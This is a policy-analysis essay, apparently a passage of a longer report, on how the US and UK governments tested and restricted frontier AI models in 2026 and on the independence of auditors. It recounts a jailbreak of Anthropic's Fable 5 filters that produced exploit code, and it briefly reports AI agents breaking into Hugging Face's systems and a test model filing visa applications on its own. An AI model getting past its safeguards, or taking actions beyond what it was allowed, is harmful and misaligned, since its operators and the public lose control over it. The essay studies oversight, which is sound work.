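Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was firmer when a House committee questioned him in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's call, so any new testing must have been quick. CAISI may also have relied on what it learned before the launch, but that hadn't led the government to object at the time.

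### Was the danger real?

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 had the same kind of ability behind filters, so a flaw in the filters could have given anyone expert hacking help. The warning also came from a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and no obvious reason to exaggerate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic's side denies that it refused.

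A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) that the restriction also came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the developer quickly ended that company's access when asked. Anthropic says nobody in the White House raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak.

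In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the order, an official gave a third explanation, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

These reasons call for different remedies. A better filter would fix a jailbreak, but it wouldn't remove a suspect company from a partner list, and no change to Fable 5 could make the government's networks more secure. Because the letter gave no reasons, Anthropic had to guess which concern to address.

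Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak revealed nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own comparison, several weaker models found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit could write it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws, which made the finding sound somewhat milder than it was.

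The comparison is useful but not conclusive. Amazon's method got Fable 5 to do things that weaker models can do, but the method might also have worked on harder tasks. A tester could check by using it to request an attack that only a Mythos-class model could write. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities. The government has never published the NSA's "proof", so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's claim.

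Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

Officials also reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, but AISI's tests suggest that no developer can provide them. A government that treats any jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal can therefore withdraw any model it chooses. Anthropic similarly said that this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

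### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled by the next day. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company first tried to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, so Anthropic made more.

The result was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests from programmers more often, and Fable 5 passes these to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

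That is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it doesn't fit well with the official's account. If the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is unclear why the government took the models off the market. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but weak against this one method, or it may have formed its view only after the shutdown.

The models returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and to its own foreign employees, without a licence. He cited "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the main protection was knowing who would use it. On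 30 June Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Lutnick, Anthropic committed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for this and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic promised considerably more in its own post.

| What Anthropic did or promised | How closely it relates to the jailbreak |
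|---|---|
| Train a classifier to block Amazon's method | Directly; it fixes the reported flaw |
| Tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards | Closely |
| Give the government expanded early access to more capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Fairly closely; it could catch the next flaw before release |
| Share reports on hackers and other threats before publishing them | Loosely |
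| Set up teams to work on shared government priorities and supply computing power for government testing and research | Very loosely |

The promises in the last row look most like an unrelated demand, but there is no evidence that anyone demanded them. Anthropic describes them as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. A company whose best products are offline has a strong incentive to offer more than officials ask for, which is one way pressure can work without an improper request.

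The government could have asked Anthropic to drop the two bans that led to the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, a much more valuable concession. No account of the June talks describes Commerce officials raising either ban, and Anthropic kept both. Sacks said the Pentagon dispute played no part in the decision. This is good evidence against the theory that the export restriction was a second attempt to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms.

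It doesn't rule out hostility as a motive. Hegseth celebrated the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials complained about the company's attitude at least as much as about its filters. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be an attitude fix that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". In September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Officials could fairly penalise a developer for fixing a flaw slowly, because that affects safety, but not for being rude.

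Part of the government may also have wanted the restriction before anyone reported a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that after the dispute over the Korean company, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Amazon's finding may then have been an opportunity to impose the restriction more than the reason for it. The NSA's earlier worry was still about security, so even if the stated reason did not fully match the real one, the motive was not necessarily political.

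### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

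The letter cited two provisions. One is a regulation about uses by military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for the order, which also covered Canadian civilians. The other provision lets the government impose "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told teiss that the Commerce Department had never used that power before.

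Four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process the law requires for identifying such technology. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because these letters don't go through the same steps as a licence application. That explanation seems to concern the licensing process, which is slightly different from the identification process the members asked about.

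The larger dispute is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Suppose a French engineer living in Texas asks Fable 5 to repair a program. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to her in Texas counts as exporting it to France. But she only sends a question and reads an answer, without seeing the weights or any of Anthropic's code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release stretches the term considerably. The export-control bureau said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology isn't in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

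The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of using it. The essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Someone with enough patience can work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

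Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds its authority at least plausible. The weights fit the definition of "technology" best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees and could shut out some of the people needed to fix the flaw. He also considers whether a dangerous answer could count as "technology", since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools. In that case, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters can't be trusted to stop such answers.

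Under this theory, the legality of the order would depend on a test result. If CAISI's testers thought the old filters were strong, their records would be some of the best evidence for anyone challenging the order.

Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law covered it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On balance, the government probably could have restricted foreigners' access to the weights, but its power to stop them from using the product looks doubtful.

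No court decided the question before the restriction ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, the legal-technology company Legion, sued on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the restriction a week later, which left the judge with much less to decide.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch.

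OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The release began on 26 June, with more testing to follow.

OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. It objected publicly that "this kind of government access process" shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users. But it described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw the step as the best route to a wider release.

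By 8 July the government had dropped the limits. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied having given OpenAI permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions on releases rest entirely with the companies. Yet a week earlier Lutnick had posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The White House could say that Fable 5 needed approval only because it was under an export restriction, but a developer deciding whether to comply would probably still notice the word "approve".

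OpenAI's case is closer to audit pressure than Anthropic's in one way, because the government was examining OpenAI's model when it made the request. Holding back a release while tests continue is clearly related to safety, but no published finding about GPT-5.6 explains why 20 partners were acceptable and 200 were not.

OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen its main rival lose two models in one evening. A person familiar with that episode told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after it. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler similarly replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the June order's voluntary path. His reply is hard to read as anything but a threat, though a fairly mild one, and it came after OpenAI had agreed.

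The timing also weakens the idea that officials simply singled out Anthropic. An administration official said in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. Two weeks later, OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, faced limits too. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a 90-minute deadline and a threat of prosecution after its launch.

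### Who chooses the first users

Developers used to choose their own early users. CNBC reported in July that the government had taken over this choice for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, along with the White House's reply that participation is "voluntary".

The documents from June support CNBC's sources, at least for that month. An annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June listed the organisations that could have Mythos 5, and Anthropic needed a licence to give it to any other. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with partners the government had approved. The White House's reply is easier to defend for the period after 8 July, when neither company was under a formal restriction. But a developer may not feel free to ignore a list from officials who switched off a model the month before.

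Controlling the list serves a safety purpose, because a developer can approve a user without knowing what an intelligence agency suspects about it, as the case of the Korean company shows. A place on the list is also valuable, since a bank that gets a model a month early can repair its software before its competitors can. Officials could therefore grant or refuse places to reward or punish the developer and its customers. There is no evidence that they have done so, but without published criteria, a customer left off the list would have trouble proving that it was being punished.

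### American testers before British ones

Washington's request to keep unreleased models away from UK AISI, which it withdrew in October, put American testers first in practice, because a developer could still give CAISI the model. This is the only one of these cases in which the demand was about testing itself. The government was trying to control who else could run an audit, rather than using an audit to get something else.

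The request had no known link to a flaw in any model. Washington might have argued that every extra tester adds a chance of a leak, and AISI's badly contained tests in July would have supported that argument. But with fewer independent testers, one government's verdict is harder to check. AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, so it is unclear how long the request was in force or how closely developers followed it.

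Tests by Britain's AISI have produced some embarrassing results for OpenAI, such as Astra's supply-chain attacks, but no public report describes the British government asking the company for anything in return. The government would be in a weak position to make demands because AISI depends on developers' goodwill.

The absence of public disputes in the EU since August says little either way, because the Commission's requests can stay private.

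### Comparing the cases

The fifth case is the Super Intelligence Force's October demand for prompt incident reports, which followed visa applications by an Anthropic test model.

| Case | Was there a test, and whose? | What officials wanted | Related to a finding? | Could the developer contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's; the NSA reviewed it and CAISI tested the safeguards | Withdrawal, then a fix and commitments | The fix was; some of the commitments only loosely | In court or by applying for a licence, but without written evidence |
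| GPT-5.6 | The government's, before release | A launch limited to about 20 approved partners | Nobody has published a finding | It could refuse, at some risk |
| Choice of early users | No single test | Government approval of partner lists | To the risk of misuse, under unpublished criteria | In law, once the export restriction ended |
| UK AISI's access | None | No unreleased models for British testers | No | It could refuse |
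| October incident reports | The developer's own | Prompt reports and corrective action | Yes | Probably, since officials named no statute |

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had a strong reason to want the testers' approval. It had filed confidentially for a public share offering a few weeks earlier, so a long shutdown threatened far more than a few weeks' sales. CAISI and the NSA kept up that pressure when they rejected Anthropic's first changes. The public evidence doesn't show whether those changes were adequate. If they weren't, the pressure was legitimate, since Anthropic could end it by building a better filter, but if they were, the testers were helping officials extract more concessions.

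But testing also helped Anthropic get its models back in less than three weeks, though foreign governments and customers were pushing for their return too. Without testing, Lutnick would have had to choose between Amazon's word and Anthropic's. Testing could not have settled the dispute with the Pentagon, because that was about what the military should be allowed to do.

The episode could also make developers more reluctant to cooperate. Anthropic had given government testers its model before launch, told officials the launch date and heard no objection. It still lost the product three days after launch. A rival might conclude that early testing offers little protection. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion and offered the government more access, though it had little power to offer less.

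Much of the evidence that would settle these questions is still secret. The four House members asked for much of it in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter that Representative Sam Liccardo's office released on 18 June. They wanted to know who had evaluated the models, whether the department had held other models to the same standard, whether Anthropic had seen the facts against it, and who would decide when the models could return. The public also hasn't seen Amazon's report or the NSA's review of it, and doesn't know why GPT-5.6 was limited.

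CAISI's comparison of Fable 5's old and new safeguards is probably the most useful missing document. It would show how weak the old safeguards were against Amazon's method, and so whether the government had a sound reason to shut the models down.

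## Are government auditors strong and independent enough?

The opposite worry is that government auditors are too weak to check developers, or that they soften findings for political or commercial reasons. The American testing centre has skilled staff, but it has little money and no permanent director, and the White House has reportedly taken more control of its work. Britain's institute has more money and publishes more, but developers can refuse it access too.

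### The American centre loses its directors

The centre began under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. It kept testing models both times it was renamed.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The reason is uncertain, but some officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

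Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, which was a reasonable argument against appointing him, but the administration could have kept him out of those tests. Many people also learn to test frontier models by working for developers. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, for example, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. If a government turns away people who worked for a developer it dislikes, its testers will come disproportionately from that developer's rivals.

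Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

### The end of public reports

In May 2026 White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the June executive order. After President Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried it out. Hindustan Times attributes both instructions to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies.

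Pausing publication made some sense while officials were designing a classified testing process, because a detailed account of how a model hacks could help attackers. But a published summary can leave out those details, as AISI's usually do. The pause has also lasted longer than its stated reason would suggest. Officials finished the testing framework by early August, but in November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

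That description is slightly too broad. The centre's joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 became public in July. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft methods document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives its users. These publications concern a foreign model and a testing method. The results still missing from public view are mainly about American developers' models, the ones the centre can test before release.

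### What $10 million buys

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years.

Running a test can be cheap. AISI's 12 successful runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 in total at the median price. But the simulated network took months to build, and experts who can build one are expensive to hire. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

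If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads (an illustrative figure), $10 million would pay for 40 people and nothing else. Those 40 would have to keep up with foreign models and those of five American developers that have signed testing agreements, and cover hacking, biology and chemistry.

Transformer reports that many people think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But no agency or developer is legally required to act on its findings. Transformer thinks the centre's tests had little influence on the June restriction of Anthropic's models, although a Commerce official told Congress that the department had relied on the centre's analysis.

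### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, to help manage the centre.

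In November two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The former officials stayed anonymous to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The AP report and the October report differ in some details but support each other. The October report also quotes a White House official defending the move, which makes it hard to dismiss as a complaint by disgruntled former staff.

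| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The White House removed Burns within days | Several outlets report it; the motive rests on unnamed officials |
| Fall resigned after three months | The Commerce Department confirmed it without giving a reason |
| Officials stopped the public assessments in June | Unnamed sources; in August, Congress asked why the reports had stopped |
| Cairncross was among those who gave the order | Unnamed sources only |
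| The centre gets $10 million a year | Public budget figures |
| Its officials report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials; an unnamed White House official described a similar plan |

Critics told AP that the executive branch could be politicising the centre's decisions, and that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. There is no public case of anyone altering a finding. The June instruction did keep findings from the public, but the reported reason was national security, not protecting developers.

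Others think closeness to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The case that it would gain influence is fairly strong. In Transformer's account of the June restriction, cabinet members, presidential aides and business leaders fought over the decision while CAISI played little part. A tester included in those discussions could have explained how serious the jailbreak was.

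The argument about money is weaker. Kratsios, who would now be one of the centre's supervisors, told the House that the centre could benefit from more resources. But Congress sets the budget, and its members wanted to know why the reports had stopped. They may be less willing to fund an office whose results they never see. The flat budget since April isn't evidence either way, because Congress had already set that year's funding.

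The White House is also divided over testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for national security to count for more in testing, while Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. A centre that reports to the White House could therefore come under pressure to be stricter or more lenient, depending on which side has more influence at the time.

### Who leads the Super Intelligence Force

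The Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has four leaders. The Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

| Leader | Other office |
|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of National Intelligence |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary at the Pentagon and its chief technology officer |
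| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service |

None of them comes from CAISSI or NIST. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that choosing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence partly addresses this concern, since his agency is responsible for consumer protection. But the planned scope of the risk report that the Force commissioned supports Toh's view. According to Stan, the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", a list that omits privacy and civil rights.

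Michael's role raises a different problem because he was the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic and called the company a "hostile party". He will build the system through which developers warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic would report its failures to an official whose department uses AI models in military operations and is fighting the company in court.

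The armed forces need to hear quickly when someone has jailbroken a model they use, but a civilian office could receive the reports and pass on only the urgent ones. If the Pentagon received every report, a developer might describe each incident as narrowly as it could, and the government would learn less about real dangers.

The Force is unlikely to become the auditor that the government lacks. It has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its first official meeting on 15 October, to make recommendations, although TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the Force's work could continue or move elsewhere. Kupor said in October that the government shouldn't just wait for companies to report that they have done their own checks. He suggested having independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to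 verify compliance, according to MeriTalk. That would take more expert staff than the government now has.

### Is Britain's institute stronger?

UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's annual budget according to AP, and almost six times its funding according to Transformer. Transformer's ratio is probably lower because it counts the loan as part of CAISI's funding. Using $10 million for CAISI's budget without the loan and $15 million with it, the two ratios imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

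AISI also seems to find more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Developers often release a new model with a "system card" that describes its abilities and risks. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each credited AISI with several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. But CAISI may have reported flaws privately or in classified form. It had found serious ones before, including two that it combined to hijack ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

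AISI publishes results that embarrass developers. It was just as open about its own badly contained tests in July 2026, which makes its reports about developers easier to believe.

AISI is this open despite its close ties to politicians and intelligence agencies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, these ties help explain AISI's influence across government. They also support the American argument for moving testers closer to the White House, with the important difference that AISI kept publishing.

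Britain may also find it easier to be frank. Most of the leading developers are American, so a critical British report does less harm to British industry than a CAISI report could do to American industry. But both testers belong to departments that want the technology sector to grow. If Britain had a developer as large as OpenAI, ministers might worry more about a report that could delay that company's next model.

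AISI's main weakness is that it needs developers' consent to test their models. More money wouldn't have given it extra days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 or stopped the US government from asking developers to withhold their models.

### How developers can limit an audit

The American road-safety agency can buy a car from a dealer, crash it and publish the result without the manufacturer's consent, but AI testers who want to examine a closed model before release have to accept whatever access the developer offers.

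The developer chooses which version of a model government auditors test. It can supply an early version and then keep training, or leave out tools that would make the model more capable. It may never offer auditors a model that it uses only inside the company.

The developer controls how long an audit lasts and what records the auditors see. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

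The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). With more time, people could probably have checked more of that output.

#### Control over publication

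In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI then backed "editorial independence". But as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

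Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over a full report, and that evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

The companies have a legitimate worry about secrets reaching a rival, but readers may need those same facts to judge a risk. Suppose an auditor finds that a safety filter checks only one message in fifty. If that rate is confidential, the auditor could report only that monitoring "could be more extensive". A contract that Reuters saw lets a developer block the publication of confidential information, so the developer would probably win a dispute over publishing the rate.

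A developer may be able to influence an auditor's report without blocking anything. METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had cut nothing important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that, when making judgement calls, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

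An honest auditor can have good reasons to make such a compromise. Suppose it expects to audit a developer four more times, and each audit would uncover one serious flaw that the developer would then fix. If publishing a harsh paragraph has a 30 percent chance of ending the arrangement, it would leave an average of 1.2 flaws (0.3 × 4) unfound. Softening the paragraph may therefore prevent more harm than publishing it. But if every auditor reasons this way, the public will see a gentler account of every developer than the evidence supports.

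#### Who picks the auditor

In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the team and choose which employees they interview. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October.

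Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so readers may want to discount its tone, but it takes most of these terms from the announcements. The announcements also include some progress, as Apollo is to spend four months working inside OpenAI, much longer than six days. Limits that protect trade secrets are reasonable, but it is harder to see why they require the company to choose who gets interviewed, since it would be most tempted to leave out the employee with the most worrying story.

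These examples involve private evaluators. Governments have a stronger bargaining position because they are also customers and can make laws. But CAISI and UK AISI also depend on developers' consent, and nobody has published the terms governing what they may say. Private reviews could also displace government ones. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked AP what role government testing really plays if officials encourage companies to hire their own evaluators.

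### How the two worries fit together

A politically directed auditor can be too harsh on one developer and too lenient on another. Suppose a testing centre finds the same moderate flaw in two models. One developer is suing the government, and the chief executive of the other has just appeared beside the president. An official could send the first result to the export-control office and do nothing with the second. If the centre publishes neither result, outsiders can't compare them, and the centre's own staff may be afraid to do so.

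A weak auditor doesn't protect developers from political pressure. If the government's testers lack the standing to tell a minister that a jailbreak is minor, the minister may act on a rumour or a call from a rival instead. This may be why OpenAI has argued for a stronger CAISI. It may also prefer friendly civilian scientists to the NSA, but a developer with a safe model does benefit from a tester that officials trust.

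Developers can also lose customers when restrictions are decided in secret. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August that a "black-box" process for restricting models could push foreign governments and companies towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Published findings would let those customers judge whether a restriction had a technical basis.

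Expertise helps keep audits from being too harsh or too lenient, because a good tester can show that an alarming result is trivial or that a reassuring one depends on a weak test. Testers also need enough legal independence from both ministers and developers to report what they found without losing their jobs or their access. If the law protected them only from ministers, they would still depend on developers for access. A legal right to examine models would also do little good if a minister could remove the director four days after the appointment.

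No current government auditor clearly combines capable testers, the power to compel access, and political independence. UK AISI and CAISI have capable testers but can't compel access, and the administration can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will. The EU's AI Office can compel access, but it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and could be pressured to treat American developers leniently.

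## What rules would make audits harder to misuse?

Most of the abuses described so far depend on a gap in an audit's terms, such as an unstated purpose, a missing end date or a finding that nobody outside the agency can see. Rules can close many of these gaps, but they slow audits, reduce secrecy or take up the time of scarce experts, and officials can get around each rule.

### Purpose and separation

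An audit agreement can state the question testers want to answer, such as whether a model can take over a simulated water utility without human help. A purpose limitation bars officials from using the model, its outputs or the finding for anything else. This would stop an operational team from borrowing the test version and a purchasing office from searching the transcripts for refusals.

Testers sometimes find things they weren't looking for. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen when it is being tested for hacking, health officials need to know. The rule therefore needs an exception for serious dangers, but officials can describe almost anything as a serious danger. Requiring them to record each use of the exception and tell the developer within a few days would at least discourage casual use.

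Separating testers from operational agencies guards against the same drift, because a hacker with an urgent mission then has no colleague among the testers to ask for a favour. But it also deprives the testers of expertise, since the NSA's staff are among the few people who can judge whether a model's attack would work on a well-defended network. A civilian centre could borrow them for a fixed period and bar them from operational work with the model they tested for some months afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend such cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and the idea seems just as useful for people who move between auditors and spy agencies. Separate agencies offer little protection, though, if one White House official supervises both.

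### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

An agency can publish what it measures and what follows from each result, while keeping the test tasks in a classified annex. This makes it harder for the agency to invent a standard for a developer it dislikes, unless it puts everything important in the annex. Before the test, the agency could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the annex, a short code computed from the document. Changing even one word of the annex changes the code, so a reviewer with a security clearance could later check that nobody had moved the threshold. However, a developer who knows the public criteria may train its model to score just below the threshold.

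Deadlines for audits limit how much an agency can pressure a developer by threatening delay. They also produce shallow tests when a model is unusually hard to assess, and a developer could use up the time by being slow to provide access. Starting the time limit only when the testers have a working connection would keep slow access from shortening the audit. An agency can still meet any deadline by calling its results "inconclusive", which may frighten customers as much as a delay would.

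With written reasons, a developer knows what to fix. In June 2026 Anthropic had to guess whether officials were worried about a jailbreak, Chinese access or the government's own networks. An appeal lets someone who didn't make the decision check those reasons, but it takes up experts' time and has to be faster than the delay it is meant to end. In a real emergency, the government may have to act before anyone can hear the appeal.

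### Equal treatment and records

An equal treatment rule would require the agency to respond the same way to the same result, or explain the difference in writing. It shouldn't require equal effort on every model, because that would waste testers' time on harmless ones. Breaches are hard to prove when there are so few developers. Suppose five developers each submit two models a year, and the agency extends two of the ten reviews. If both extensions fall on one developer, it looks as if the agency is targeting that developer, but this would happen by chance in one year out of nine. The agency could use a lottery to choose which qualifying models get deeper tests than usual. That would be more convincing than a promise to be fair, though it would sometimes select a model of little interest.

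Logs let a later reviewer see who used the model, what they asked and where the answers went. They work best if someone other than the testers, such as an inspector general, keeps them. They can also contain working attacks, so they need strong protection. The bigger weakness is that test logs don't capture a phone call in which an official hints that a review might finish sooner. A logging rule should therefore also cover officials' contacts with the developer while a test is under way.

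Deleting or returning the test version removes the temptation to keep using it. But a disputed test then can't be repeated unless the developer keeps a sealed copy and records its fingerprint. A government that holds the weights can't prove that it has deleted every copy, so it is safer not to hand them over.

Reports to a legislature can reveal patterns that no single developer would notice. The risks are leaks and legislators with grudges of their own. A legislature can also lose interest when it is on good terms with the executive, but close scrutiny seems more likely in Washington next year. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers' promises to investigate AI companies, among others. Detailed audit reports would help those lawmakers check the administration but would also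 give them material to use against a developer.

### How chemical inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has well-developed rules for inspecting sites that have legitimate secrets. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, mentions the convention's inspections as a precedent from another industry whose products can be misused.

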